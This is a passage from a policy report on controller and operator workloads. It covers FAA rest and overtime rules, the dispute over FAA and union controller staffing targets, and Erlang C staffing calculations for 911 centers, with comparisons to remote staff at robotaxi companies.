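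The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) expected the 2-2-1 schedule to be eliminated in fiscal year 2026, but that did not happen. In July 2025, union president Nick Daniels told representatives in NATCA's *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025) that schedules for 2026 could rotate in either direction, and that the union and the FAA would look at the 2-2-1 again for 2027. He also announced that the requirement for 12 hours of rest before a midnight shift would be suspended because facilities with midnight shifts did not have enough people to apply it. The suspension took effect on January 1, 2026, through the FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) and expires at the end of December, so the requirement should return in 2027 unless the FAA extends the suspension.

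The FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026), a notice in effect since August 6, forbids supervisors to let anyone sleep in the areas where controllers separate aircraft. It does not rule out naps in a break room, which the 2024 memorandum had promised for midnight shifts. The memorandum also promised a policy with a minimum length for rest breaks, and the notice repeats the promise without giving a number. A nap is useful only if the controller has time to wake up properly before returning to the screen.

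### What hours do to attention

Limits on hours guard against two separate problems. One is vigilance loss, in which people get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. It can affect even well-rested people. The other is fatigue from too little sleep or from working during the body's usual sleep hours.

The Washington collision illustrates the difference between too little rest between shifts and too long without a break. Homendy told Congress that the NTSB had looked at how long the controllers and the supervisor had been awake and how much chance they'd had to sleep, and found they were unlikely to have been fatigued. The board still thought the supervisor's long stretch of work had probably dulled his alertness. A break might have helped him, but a longer rest between shifts would not have.

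The evidence for limiting screen time is fairly old. In Thackray and Touchstone's 1989 radar simulation, which the NTSB relied on, detection slowed after 90 minutes, while the union contract allows two hours. The study is a reasonable basis for having a limit, but it gives little support for the two-hour figure, which was negotiated. Slower detection in a laboratory also doesn't establish how many more errors a working controller would make, since real traffic gives controllers something to do besides watch.

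Even experienced tower controllers can be slow to notice abnormal events. A 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues tracked where such controllers looked and how quickly they noticed these events. Average detection times ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. The conflict alert in Washington sounded 26 seconds before the collision. The NTSB cited the study to explain how the focus of a controller's attention affects detection. The range does not measure how much tiredness slows detection.

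The effects of night work and short rest are harder to measure. In 2014, a National Academies committee warned that backward schedules do not allow enough restorative sleep, particularly before the midnight shift, and asked for research on how staffing levels relate to safety risks. Nobody did that research, so the 2025 committee could not separate the effect of the schedules from the effect of short staffing. It also lacked the confidential data on close calls and fatigue reports that might have helped. The FAA has good reason to lengthen rests, but it cannot yet say how much risk the suspended rule would have removed.

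### When there are too few people

Overtime rose from 1.7 percent of controllers' time in 2013 to 7.3 percent in 2025, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. Its annual cost rose from $53 million to $259 million. The FAA describes the levels since 2023 as far beyond any reasonable use of mandatory overtime, and links chronic overtime to fatigue, burnout and resignations.

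Overtime of 7.3 percent would add about three hours to a 40-hour week if it were spread evenly, but it isn't, and controllers often work it as a whole extra shift on a day off. The federal regulation permits a six-day week indefinitely. The 2024 memorandum bars the FAA from forcing overtime on more than two sets of days off in a row, so the FAA could still require a six-day week in two weeks out of three. The contract requires managers to excuse a controller whose health or efficiency may suffer, but the managers decide whether that is the case.

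In the memorandum, the FAA committed to reducing traffic if the longer rests left a shift short of people. A year later, the two sides suspended one of the rests instead. The choice is understandable, because delayed flights are visible the same day and a tired controller usually gets through the night without incident. But it relaxed the limit when staff were short, which is when the limit mattered most.

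Hiring more people would not fix everything. The National Academies committee found that overtime had also grown at facilities that were not short of staff, and suspected that inefficient scheduling was a cause. The FAA began testing scheduling software with the union in fiscal year 2012 but never managed to put it into use. Local managers still draw up schedules by hand, without a robust tool to enforce the fatigue rules and use available staff well.

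Scheduling became the center of a dispute in 2026. The FAA wants controllers to spend more of each shift on position, and its administrator, Bryan Bedford, tied part of a pay raise to getting more use out of the workforce. Senators Duckworth and Durbin objected that controllers had already worked under mandatory overtime for years. Democrats on a House subcommittee accused Bedford of trying to "squeeze" an overstretched workforce (Wagner, 2026, *FAA administrator defends withholding part of ATC pay raise*). More than 400 people identifying themselves as controllers said the system was at a breaking point (Giaritelli, 2026, *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA*), but they chose to come forward and are not a random sample of the workforce. In October the FAA and the union agreed to the 2.8 percent raise and new procedures for scheduling and tracking time (Ryan,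 2026, *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase*).

Both sides may be right about the hours, because a controller can spend only about half of a shift handling traffic and still be exhausted. Sleep depends on when shifts start and how many there are in a week. More minutes at the screen would raise the risk of vigilance loss, while a sixth day or a backward rotation cuts into sleep. A company that counts only the time its agents spend on requests would miss the lost sleep.

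### Europe and the 911 center

The European Union lets the organizations that run air traffic control set their own limits on work and rest. Regulation 2017/373 requires each one to set maximums for time at the screen without a break, hours per shift, consecutive working days and consecutive night duties, to set minimum rest periods, and to consult its controllers about the schedule. A quiet tower and a busy center can therefore have different limits, but this approach relies on a regulator that is able and willing to reject a bad roster.

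Europe's general working-time law sets a baseline of 11 consecutive hours off in every 24 and a break in any working day longer than six hours, with exceptions for round-the-clock services. An ordinary European office worker's standard daily rest is an hour longer than the one American controllers won in 2024.

American 911 dispatchers have no equivalent of either system. Federal labor law requires overtime pay after 40 hours a week but doesn't cap adults' hours, so the limits depend on the state, the employer and any union contract. A dispatcher may therefore work a 12-hour shift that would be illegal in a control tower, even though tracking a police chase by radio takes much the same sustained attention as controlling aircraft.

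### Three clocks for remote staff

Robot companies in the United States largely choose their own hours, roughly as dispatch centers do. Aurora's 12-hour shifts would break the 1962 rule for tower operators. Tesla's 7.5 hours in the seat, with lunch and two short breaks, would just fit the controllers' two-hour limit if the breaks were evenly spaced, since each stretch would last about 1 hour 50 minutes. Of these patterns, only May Mobility's, with a break after every 75 minutes, stays within the 90 minutes after which detection slowed in the 1989 experiment.

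The right limit depends on what the person is doing, and two hours is probably too long for someone who watches robots continuously, as Baemin's operators once did. Cummings saw average brain activity drop after about 20 minutes of simulated driving, and a person watching a robot that is working normally has even less to do than a driver. A company can shorten the stretches by rotating people between watching and other work. May Mobility's 75 minutes looks like a sensible outer limit until somebody tests this job directly.

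Remote driving resembles a controller's work more closely, because attention can't lapse while the vehicle is moving. American truck drivers may drive for eight hours before they must take a 30-minute break, and European truck drivers for four and a half hours before a 45-minute one. These limits are a poor guide for remote drivers, who see the road with a delay and can't feel it. The controllers' two hours is a better starting point, and it should be a strict limit. The break also has to fall between drives, so a driver near the limit shouldn't begin a trip that will run past it.

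The two-hour rule matters least for agents who answer separate requests. Each new request renews the agent's attention, and breaks are easy to arrange because the software can send the next request to somebody else. Breaks do require more staff. With 10 minutes off after every 75, a center that needs 70 people at their screens must have about 79 at work. The larger danger is probably that a tired agent, at the end of a long night shift, will approve a path after only a glance. Limits on shift length and consecutive nights, along with minimum rest between shifts, would help these agents more than a limit on continuous screen time.

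A control tower has to be staffed through its own night, but a robot company with centers on two continents can send requests made during the American night to people working in daylight. At Waymo, using a center abroad adds about 100 milliseconds of delay each way, which is too short to matter for answering a question. Sending requests abroad avoids night work as long as the company doesn't also ask the staff there to cover their own night.

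Any of these limits needs a rule for what happens when staff run short. The software that distributes requests could stop sending them to an agent who has reached the limit, and the company would then have to call in a colleague or take cars off the road. The controllers' contract lets a supervisor who is short of people and has aircraft waiting decide whether to enforce the limit.

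## How many controllers the United States needs: the dispute over 14,633 and 12,563

The FAA employs many more controllers than it needs handling traffic at any one time, because others must fill in for those on a break, on leave or in training. In May 2026 it cut its staffing target from 14,633 controllers to 12,563. Very little of the cut came from changes in air traffic. The FAA and the controllers' union disagree mainly about how many hours a year a controller needs for everything except handling traffic.

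### How one seat becomes ten jobs

The relief factor is the number of controllers needed to staff one position around the clock. A position that is open 24 hours a day needs 6 shifts a day if each controller spends 4 hours of a shift on position, and 4.8 if each spends 5 hours. Because of days off, leave and whole days of training, each controller handles traffic on an average of 208 shifts a year. Covering 6 shifts a day, or 2,190 a year, therefore takes 2,190 / 208 = 10.5 controllers, and covering 4.8 shifts a day takes 8.4. The extra hour on position lowers the relief factor by about two.

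Most positions open and close as traffic rises and falls, so the FAA needs a longer calculation. The National Academies described the method that the agency's finance office runs for each of its 313 facilities. Analysts use a year of traffic records and standard task times to work out how many positions must be open in every quarter-hour. A program then covers those positions with eight-hour shifts, each with two 15-minute breaks, a half-hour meal and no more than two hours on position at a stretch. The result is the number of controllers the facility needs on each day of the year.

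The analysts then fit a line relating the staff needed each day to the number of flights. They use it to estimate the staff needed on a day with more traffic than 90 percent of days in the year, now and up to 13 years ahead. Finally, they multiply that estimate by an availability factor to get the number of controllers the facility must employ.

Two other calculations keep the result from being too low. One divides the facility's yearly hours on position by 5 hours times 208 shifts, so that its controllers average no more than five hours on position per shift. The other, meant for small facilities, starts from an agreed minimum crew. Each facility's target is the highest of the three results. The five-hour check has added about 500 controllers to the national total since 2017, and in 2024 it determined the target at 78 percent of the facilities with the highest ratings.

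A facility's hiring goal also depends on how many people will leave and how many trainees will fail. In an example from the National Academies, a facility has 207 people and a target of 204, but it still has to hire 20. It expects 17 people to leave, which would put it 14 short, and it needs another 6 hires to make up for trainees who fail. It has to hire before the gap appears because, according to the National Academies, a new hire takes at least 4.8 years on average to go from a job offer to full certification at a center that handles cruising traffic.

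### Two allowances for the same job

In 2012 the FAA set up a working group with the controllers' union, NATCA, to decide where new hires and transfers should go. By 2016 the group had its own method for calculating targets, and NATCA (2022) later announced an agreement to include those targets in the FAA's annual workforce plan. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2025* lists a joint target for every facility.

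The joint method starts with a survey in which the manager and the union representative at each facility mark on a spreadsheet which positions must be open in each half-hour of a typical busy day. Analysts compare the answers with the hours the facility covered on ten past days with similar traffic, and adjust any that differ too much. They divide the resulting hours by eight, multiply by 1.3 to allow for breaks, and apply the group's own availability factor. A facility with 28.5 hours to cover needs 28.5 / 8 × 1.3 = 4.6 controllers that day, rounded up to five.

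The two methods look very different but agree almost exactly about the busy day. Dividing each 2024 total by its availability factor gives about 6,727 controllers for the finance method and 6,838 for the joint one. (The first figure is rough, because the five-hour check doesn't use the factor.) Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the factor itself, which the National Academies broke down as follows:

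| Hours per controller per year | Finance method | Joint method |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time hours | 2,087 | 2,087 |
| Leave | 357 | 384 |
| Other duties set aside | 128 | 336 |
| Hours left | 1,602 | 1,367 |
| Availability factor | 1.82 | 2.14 |
| National target, 2024 | 12,242 | 14,633 |

The factor is the full-time hours divided by the hours left, multiplied by 7/5 because people work five days in seven. The other duties include training, teaching trainees, meetings and performance reviews. The finance office found 200 hours of these duties in the timekeeping records and assumed that controllers could do 72 of those hours when traffic was slow. The working group also counted the training and meetings that FAA orders and the union contract call for, whether or not they took place, and set aside all 336 hours.

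### What the National Academies concluded

Congress asked the National Academies to compare the two methods. The Academies' committee reported in June 2025 that 200 hours was probably too low and 336 probably too high. It could not give a better number because the FAA's time records are unreliable. "Available" is the default category, so the records count some training and meetings as available time.

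The committee preferred the finance method, mainly because it can forecast. The joint survey covers one busy day and does not forecast traffic three years from now, when today's trainees will start to certify. But the committee also found that the finance method's task times were old, with those for towers dating from 2008.

The National Academies also blamed the shortage on low hiring, a problem separate from the formulas. From 2013 to 2023 the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers its own method called for, partly because of two government shutdowns and the pandemic. Controllers were also poorly distributed, with about 30 percent of facilities more than 10 percent below target and about 30 percent more than 10 percent above it.

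The facility tables in the FAA's 2026 workforce plan show that staffing is still uneven under the new targets. In September 2025, the tower at Teterboro, a busy business-jet airport in New Jersey, had 16 certified controllers against a target of 28, while the facility at Reading, Pennsylvania, had 17 against a target of 11. The FAA relies largely on controllers volunteering to transfer to even this out, but of about 218 controllers a year who left facilities well above target, only 45 moved to facilities well below.

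A higher national target would not have fixed either problem.

### The case for 14,633

The union rejected the report the day it came out. NATCA's *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025) called the finance method the root cause of the staffing crisis. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that for a decade the FAA didn't hire the number the method produced.

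The union's argument about the records is better. When a facility is short of people, controllers handle traffic first and skip or rush training. A target calculated from the hours they actually spent on training leaves out the hours they missed, so the shortage lowers the next target. The committee partly accepted this. It had heard from former facility managers, FAA staff and the union that some facilities were skipping or rushing training, and it noted that past records can't show how much training should have taken place.

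The need for training has probably grown since the working group made its estimate. The group's 336 hours include 95 for teaching trainees, based on 2022, when facilities had about 2,600 people in training. In September 2025 they had about 3,500, if the FAA counted the same categories. The committee warned that a temporary surge in trainees shouldn't raise a permanent target, but the FAA plans to hire even more trainees in each of the next two years.

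The union also argues that the people who run a facility know best which positions it has to open. In an undated statement, NATCA said that the joint survey drew on experts at every facility and that the research nonprofit MITRE had verified and validated the result. NATCA (2024) asked the FAA to replace its "Finance-driven" plan with the survey's targets.

The union said in 2025 that the FAA was about 3,800 controllers short, but that figure is 14,633 minus the 10,800 the FAA had, so it can't be evidence for the higher target. The union also said that more than 41 percent of certified controllers work ten-hour days, six days a week. If they did so all year, overtime would be well over 10 percent of all hours. The FAA recorded 7.3 percent, so that many controllers can't usually be working that schedule, though it may be common in some weeks.

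### The case for 12,563

The FAA's best evidence is how controllers spend their shifts. According to the FAA's plan, average time on position fell from 4.68 hours in 2008 to 4.01 in 2025. In 2025 controllers also spent 1.2 hours on other duties and an hour on meals and breaks, and had 2.3 hours "available". These figures add up to 8.5 hours, so they can't all be exact for an eight-hour shift. Some of the 2.3 hours, but probably not all, is training that nobody recorded properly. The remaining time, together with the inefficient scheduling that the National Academies suspected, gives the FAA good reason to think it is using controllers' time poorly.

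Press coverage tended to attribute the new target to expected efficiency gains. AvBrief's *FAA Says It Can Cut 2,000 Controller Positions From ‘Full Staffing’ Level* reported that the agency expected to need fewer controllers because of better scheduling, equipment and automation. The plan itself attributes the cut to a lower availability factor, 1.87 instead of 2.14. By the formula above, a factor of 1.87 allows about 525 hours a year for leave and other duties, compared with the finance office's 485 and the working group's 720.

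The FAA moved about 40 hours toward the union's position, out of the 235 that had separated them. Multiplying the finance method's 2024 target by 1.87 / 1.82 gives about 12,580, close to the new target of 12,563. This is only a rough check, because traffic forecasts have changed since then, but it suggests the new target comes from essentially the old finance method with a slightly larger allowance.

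The plan estimates that modern scheduling software could raise controllers' average time on position from about four hours to more than five, which would make the existing workforce equivalent to the target. The arithmetic is right, since 11,000 people working 25 percent longer on position do the work of 13,750. But the finance method uses five hours as a ceiling and adds staff when a facility's controllers would average more. The National Academies found that facility averages in fiscal year 2024 ranged from 2.98 to 5.08 hours, so the FAA is proposing that controllers nationwide average about as much time on position as those at the facility with the highest average.

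That seems too optimistic. Some of the slack is at quiet facilities, and having controllers there spend more time on position would not help Teterboro. Some of it falls in the middle of the day between two peaks, and one shift often can't cover both. More time on position also leaves less time for training, while the FAA has more trainees than it has had in years. An average of four and a half hours might be achievable, but the plan gives no facility-by-facility estimate to support any particular number.

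Under the plan, the FAA will also count each trainee as a fraction of a certified controller, as the National Academies recommended, because trainees handle traffic on the positions they have qualified for. The change is fair, but together with the lower target it makes the shortage look much smaller without any new hiring. In April 2026, before counting trainees, the FAA was about 3,600 certified controllers short of 14,633 and about 1,600 short of 12,563.

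### Hiring and the withheld raise

The lower target has not slowed hiring. The 2025 and 2026 plans contain the same goals of 2,200, 2,300 and 2,400 trainees for fiscal years 2026 to 2028, because hiring is limited by how many people the FAA can train. The agency hired a record 2,235 trainees in fiscal year 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*). Based on the FAA's forecast of losses, about a third of a year's trainees are likely to drop out or fail at the academy. The agency expects to have 11,312 certified controllers at the end of fiscal year 2028, about 1,250 below the reduced target. For now, the target matters more for budgets and for deciding which facilities are short-staffed than for hiring.

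The raise that the FAA withheld in 2026 was part of the same argument. Congress had set aside $140 million for a 3.8 percent increase, but controllers at first received only 1 percent. *Senators Press FAA Over Controller Pay Raise* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the law let the FAA administrator alone decide whether scheduling or other efficiencies had improved enough to release the rest. The October settlement backdated the remaining 2.8 percent to January 1. Besides time tracking, it ties schedules to expected traffic and changes how controllers are reassigned, according to *US air traffic controllers to get 2.8% pay raise under FAA deal* (Shepardson and Oladipo, 2026). Ryan reported that transfers will go first to the facilities with the worst shortages.

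Time tracking could do more to settle the dispute than either side's formula. With a year or two of accurate records, the FAA would know how long training and meetings take and how much of the "available" time is really free. Someone would still have to decide how much training controllers should have.

### Modeled work or the judgment of staff

The finance method gives the same answer for the same traffic, whoever runs it, but it misses a great deal about individual places because it sets targets mainly by traffic on a busy day. Anchorage's center and Miami's tower have similar targets, 92 and 98 controllers, although Miami handles nearly three times as many flights a year. Miami's traffic is heavy all year, whereas Anchorage has a busy season, so Miami controllers have fewer slow days for training.

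A survey of experienced staff can pick up such things, and it reflects how people work now, not how they worked in 2008. But the two people who fill it in would both like more colleagues. The working group didn't tell them what data to use, and nobody surveyed the same facilities again to see whether the answers were stable. MITRE checked the answers against the hours that facilities had covered in the past, but those hours partly reflect earlier finance targets, so a facility that had been short-staffed for years could look normal.

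The National Academies proposed a sensible compromise in which the finance method would set a baseline and a facility that thinks it has special conditions could ask for a structured survey. The FAA's description of its new staffing model includes the lower factor and the new way of counting trainees, but no such survey. The union told AvBrief that it had not been involved in developing the plan.

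Neither method has been shown to pass the most important test, which is whether facilities that meet its staffing targets are safer than those below them. The committee suggested comparing close calls at facilities within 10 percent of target with those at facilities further above or below. The FAA has confidential reports from controllers and a system that picks out risky encounters from radar data, but the committee did not have these records. According to the National Academies, aircraft at the centers lost standard separation 1,026 times in fiscal year 2023, 16 percent less often than the average for 2017 to 2019, but the public totals don't show how many controllers were working at the time.

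12,563 and 14,633 are both estimates of how many controllers it takes to follow the rules on a busy day. Neither includes the longer rests between shifts that the FAA and the union agreed on in 2024, because both methods cover one 24-hour period at a time.

### What a robot company would have to publish

Waymo's figure of about 70 agents on duty is the only comparable number from an American robotaxi company. The number of agents Waymo needs to employ depends on what "on duty" means. Assuming agents work 208 eight-hour shifts a year, as controllers do, Waymo needs about 370 if "on duty" means on shift. It needs about 740 if the term means at the screen and each agent spends four hours a shift there. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer, or whether 70 agents on duty is enough.

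An audit like the one the National Academies carried out would need the following figures:

| Step | What the FAA uses | What a robot company would provide | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work arriving | Flights in each quarter-hour | Requests in each quarter-hour, by city | Auditor |
| Time per task | Standard task times | Handling times by type of request, including the slowest | Auditor |
| Demand covered | A day busier than 90 percent of the year | The busiest level it staffs for, and what it does beyond that | Public |
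| Time away from the seat | Availability factor | Hours for breaks, leave and training per agent | Public |
| People in place | Target, certified staff and trainees at each facility | The same for each operations center, including contractors | Public |
| Strain | Time on position and overtime | The same, along with time spent waiting for requests | Public |

The companies have refused to disclose figures like those in the first two rows, so a confidential auditor is a reasonable compromise. The figures in the other rows would reveal little to a competitor. The FAA publishes target and staffing figures for hundreds of towers and centers, some with only ten controllers.

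The "demand covered" row needs the most explanation. A target for the 90th percentile day leaves about 36 busier days a year, and on those days the FAA can delay flights. A robot company should have to state what happens to cars already on the road when requests exceed the level it staffs for. It should also measure demand over short intervals, since a daily average would hide a 15-minute surge. For request-based work, the queueing formula that 911 centers use can convert the first two rows into a number of seats.

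The company would also have to explain its method well enough for somebody else to repeat it. The National Academies could not find any public document describing the finance method, and judged that another modeler could not replicate the joint method's results either, even though that method was much better documented. A robot company can do better with little extra work, because its software already records when each request arrived, who answered and how long it took. An auditor could run a past month through the company's calculation, compare the result with the number of agents who were at their screens, and check whether waits or bad advice increased when there were too few.

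The logs won't show how much training an agent needs or whether a quick answer was also careful, so the auditor should also survey agents and shift supervisors. They have an interest in a higher staffing number, as the company does in a lower one, and their answers about specific hours in the log would be easier to check than their opinions on the right staffing level. The regulator should secure access to the safety records before the audit begins, since the National Academies committee had to work without them.

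## Ninety percent in fifteen seconds: staffing a 911 center

The FAA bases its staffing targets on the positions that have to be open, but a 911 center can start from how quickly calls must be answered. The main American rule for these centers sets that time, and the number of call-takers needed follows from it. Leese (2016), in *Next Generation 9-1-1 Staffing*, doubted that anyone would find a standard ratio of staff to calls or to population.

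### What the clock measures

The National Emergency Number Association (NENA), the professional body for 911, says that a center "shall" answer 90 percent of 911 calls within 15 seconds and "should" answer 95 percent within 20. *Learn more about NENA Standards*, from the local authority Morgan 911, reproduces the text. The first part is a requirement and the second a recommendation, although a state can make both mandatory, as Utah has.

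The clock starts when the call reaches the center and stops when the caller and the call-taker can hear each other. It doesn't include the time needed to find out what is wrong or send an ambulance. A center must measure its performance over at least a full month of calls, and the local authority may also check by the week or day if it wants more detail.

Averaging over a month can easily hide a terrible evening. If calls came in evenly, a center could answer every call promptly for 27 days and none promptly for three, and still report 90 percent. Utah averages over a full calendar year, which would allow 36 such days. No real center's failures would be grouped this neatly.

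### Where fifteen seconds came from

The standard for answering calls has varied. EMS1's *Calif dispatch center falls below national average standards* gave the national standard for 2015 as 90 percent in 10 seconds; the center it covered reached 79 percent. A District of Columbia Fire and EMS Department presentation cites an older fire-protection standard, NFPA 1221, which called for 95 percent in 15 seconds and 99 percent in 40. NENA's 2020 standard replaced several earlier NENA documents. According to NENA's *New Call-Processing Standard Now Available*, it worked with the fire-protection association and APCO, the other large professional body for emergency communications, to align their standards.

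Sources disagree about how quickly the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) requires 911 calls to be answered. The association folded its old standard into a new one, NFPA 1225, in 2022. Utah cites section 15.4.1 of NFPA 1225 as a source for 15 and 20 seconds. But the association's magazine, NFPA Journal (2023), refers to a "10-second requirement", and CONFIRE, a California fire dispatch agency, also reads the standard as 90 percent in 10 seconds. I suspect the 10-second figure is left over from earlier rules. The difference matters very little for staffing.

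More importantly, NFPA 1225 also limits how long a center may take to process a call after answering it, which NENA's rule does not. People in the field have argued for years about the 60-second target. Staff at 911 centers told the researcher Fuller, who studied 1.2 million call records for NFPA's research foundation, that getting the information right matters more than speed. Chuck Berdan, a former center director who has worked on the standard for nearly three decades, replied that a call-taker needs only a location, a phone number and the nature of the problem before sending help.

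Fuller found that centers following NFPA 1225 took an average of 1 minute 18 seconds to process a call, against nearly 7 minutes at centers following no standard. The standard may not explain the whole gap, because centers with the money and software to track their times probably differ from the others in many ways. Centers that followed the standard still met the 60-second target on only 65 percent of calls.

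No comparable evidence supports these particular numbers. According to NFPA Journal, few centers seem able to meet the requirements, and there is no scientific evidence that these specific times are vital. Fuller worried that an unreachable target discourages centers from trying, and that pursuing it uses money a town could spend on ambulances. Answering sooner is better for someone who has stopped breathing, but nobody has shown that 15 seconds is the point beyond which a faster answer isn't worth the cost. The target is a convention, much like Eurocontrol's 70 percent.

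### From calls to call-takers

A 911 center can use the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a caller must wait, to work out how many call-takers it needs to meet the 15-second target. The calculation uses the offered load (A), the number of call-takers (N), and the handling time (H).

A center that gets 60 calls an hour, each lasting 3 minutes, has a load A of 60 / 20 = 3 erlangs, because 3 minutes is a twentieth of an hour. Three call-takers could handle this only if each call arrived exactly as another ended. Calls come at random, so the center needs more people, and the Erlang C formula gives the number needed.

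The first step is to work out how often the center has no callers, one caller, two callers and so on. Give the state with no callers a weight of 1. Each further caller multiplies the weight by the load divided by the new number of callers, because more calls in progress means that calls end more often. With 3 erlangs the multipliers are 3/1, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and 3/5, and the weights are:

| Callers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
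|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.375 | 2.025 |

Suppose there are five call-takers. In the first five columns somebody is free, and those weights add up to 16.375. With five or more callers everyone is busy, and any new caller has to wait. The multiplier then stays at 3/5, because the call-takers can handle only five calls at once however long the queue gets. The weights for five callers, six, seven and so on without limit add up to 2.025 / (1 − 3/5) = 5.0625. The chance that a new caller finds everyone busy is therefore 5.0625 / (16.375 + 5.0625), or 23.6 percent.

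In symbols:

P(wait) = W / (S + W)

S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

W = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

S covers the time when somebody is free, and W covers the time when nobody is. An exclamation mark after a number means multiplying together all the whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 4! is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.

Some of the people who wait get through quickly, and the second step counts them:

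Share answered within t seconds = 1 − P(wait) × e^(−(N − A) × t/H)

N − A is the spare capacity, here 5 − 3 = 2 call-takers. A queue clears faster when there is more spare capacity and calls are shorter. After 15 seconds the exponential is e^(−2 × 15/180), or 0.85, so 85 percent of those who had to wait are still waiting. They make up 20 percent of all callers, so five call-takers answer 80 percent of calls within 15 seconds, short of the 90 percent target.

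With six call-takers, the chance of waiting drops to 9.9 percent, and 7.7 percent of callers are still waiting after 15 seconds. The center answers 92 percent of calls in time, which meets the 90 percent standard, and each call-taker is busy half the time.

| Seats | Share of time busy | Callers who must wait | Answered in 15 seconds | Answered in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
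| 5 | 60% | 24% | 80% | 81% |
| 6 | 50% | 10% | 92% | 93% |
| 7 | 43% | 4% | 97% | 98% |

The last two columns are nearly the same because, when calls take three minutes, someone who has already waited 15 seconds is unlikely to get through in the next five. This center would therefore need a seventh call-taker to meet the recommendation of 95 percent in 20 seconds. The dispute over 10 or 15 seconds doesn't affect its staffing, since six call-takers would also answer 92 percent within 10 seconds.

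### Ten small centers or one large one

Ten towns that each run a center like this need 60 seats in total. If they merged into one center with 600 calls an hour, the load would be 30 erlangs, and by the Erlang C formula they would need only 37 seats. Each call-taker would be busy about 81 percent of the time, and 91 percent of callers would get an answer within 15 seconds.

Merging centers saves seats because, with one queue, a call can't wait in one town while a call-taker sits idle in the next. Random swings in call volume also become smaller relative to the total as the total grows, so one large center needs seven seats above its load, while ten small ones together need thirty. Meeting the 20-second recommendation as well would take 38 seats in a merged center or 70 across ten separate ones.

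In its staffing tool, RETAINS, APCO defines agent occupancy as the share of an hour in which a person is busy processing calls, and gives 80 to 90 percent as desirable. The small center can't get near that and still answer on time. Even four call-takers would be busy only 75 percent of the time, and they would answer barely half the calls within 15 seconds. A manager who aims for 80 percent at a small center will cut seats that the answer-time standard requires. According to Leese, high occupancy also leads to burnout and staff leaving.

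The merged center's efficiency also makes it more vulnerable to forecast errors. If calls rise by a fifth on a holiday, the small center with six seats still answers 84 percent within 15 seconds. The merged center with 37 seats answers only about 25 percent, because its load rises to 36 erlangs and leaves almost no spare capacity. A rise of a fifth is less common across ten towns at once than in one town, but weather and holidays can affect a whole region. Some of the 23 seats saved by merging had served as a reserve, and a merged center should restore part of it.

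Arkansas passed a law in 2019 to reduce its 114 centers to no more than 77, but still had 100 in 2022. Incompatible dispatch software was one obstacle. Merging centers also causes hardship that the seat count doesn't include.

### What the formula takes for granted

Erlang C assumes that callers act independently, that calls arrive at a steady average rate and that nobody hangs up, but none of these is quite true of a 911 center.

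Calls stop being independent when many people see the same thing. A fire officer writing in Firehouse's *Dispatch Times* described 15 calls about one building explosion arriving in quick succession, and dozens at once for minor crashes on the interstate. If 15 calls reach six free call-takers together and each takes three minutes, nine callers wait, and the last of them waits about four and a half minutes on average. Duplicate reports probably take less time than that, but a caller with a heart attack may be waiting behind them, and staffing to meet the standard in an ordinary month would not prevent that wait.

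Wrongly assuming a steady call rate does more everyday damage. Suppose the small center's 60 calls an hour are an average of 90 during the day and 30 at night. Six call-takers around the clock would answer 63 percent of daytime calls within 15 seconds and nearly all the calls at night. Overall, they would answer 72 percent of calls in time, instead of the 92 percent expected at a steady rate. The remedy is to run the formula separately for each hour of the week, which is more work but not difficult.

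Callers who hang up shorten the queue for everybody else, so a real center often does better than Erlang C predicts. Whether those calls are counted also changes the center's reported performance. The standards body ASTM (1992) defined an abandoned call as one in which the caller disconnects before anyone answers, and Utah leaves such calls out of its answer-time measure. Under that rule, a center that gets 100 calls, answers 80 in time and 10 late, and loses the other 10 will report 89 percent answered in time, although it served only 80 percent of its callers promptly.

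Callers who hang up often dial again. Duncan (2026), in *America's 911 System Is Facing Its Own Emergency*, describes an Oakland woman who began to hemorrhage on July 4, 2023, a few weeks after giving birth. She and her husband dialed repeatedly on two phones, and nobody picked up. Redialing turns one emergency into several calls, which makes the load look larger than it is and again violates the assumption that calls are independent, when the center is already behind.

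The formula also assumes that every caller gets into the queue, which depends on the phone lines. Under a separate rule in *Chapter I Standards*, from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), callers should get no more than one busy signal per 100 attempts.

### Utah, Los Angeles and Atlanta

Utah went furthest in using the formula as law, or something close to it. The Utah Communications Authority's *911 Minimum Standards and Best Practices* (2019) required every center to run a forecasting program based on Erlang C. The authority fixed the inputs at 95 percent of calls answered in 15 seconds, the center's own average call length, and 10 seconds of wrap-up after each call. Each center had to have the recommended number of call-takers at all times, which means seven seats in the 60-call example. The count left out dispatchers, whose work doesn't arrive as a queue of calls.

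UCA's 2021 edition of the standards dropped Erlang C and required two people answering 911 calls at all times, plus enough staff to answer 90 percent of calls within 15 seconds and 95 percent within 20. A center may also meet the rule through an agreement with another center in the state that can take its calls and send a full response. UCA's 2025 edition keeps this approach. UCA gives no reason for the change, but the new version has a clear advantage because it measures how quickly callers get an answer and lets each center decide how to meet the targets. A UCA guide suggests mandatory overtime as one way to do so, which means the rule protects callers better than staff.

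The two-person minimum matters in a rural state. By the Erlang C queueing formula, one person can answer 90 percent of three-minute calls within 15 seconds only if no more than about two come in an hour. Two people can meet both of Utah's answer-time standards at up to about seven calls an hour.

Los Angeles used the formula to ask for people. Los Angeles Police Department's *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026) reports that with an average of 332 calls an hour, an Erlang calculator gave 100 operators per 24 hours to reach 90 percent in 15 seconds, which the department describes as a state mandate. It had far fewer:

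| Date | Operators assigned to 911 | Calls | Answered in 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 4, 2024 | 24 | 8,316 | 45.30% |
| August 4, 2025 | 34 | 8,152 | 64.52% |
| August 14, 2024 | 27 | 8,112 | 46.82% |
| August 14, 2025 | 28 | 8,591 | 43.80% |

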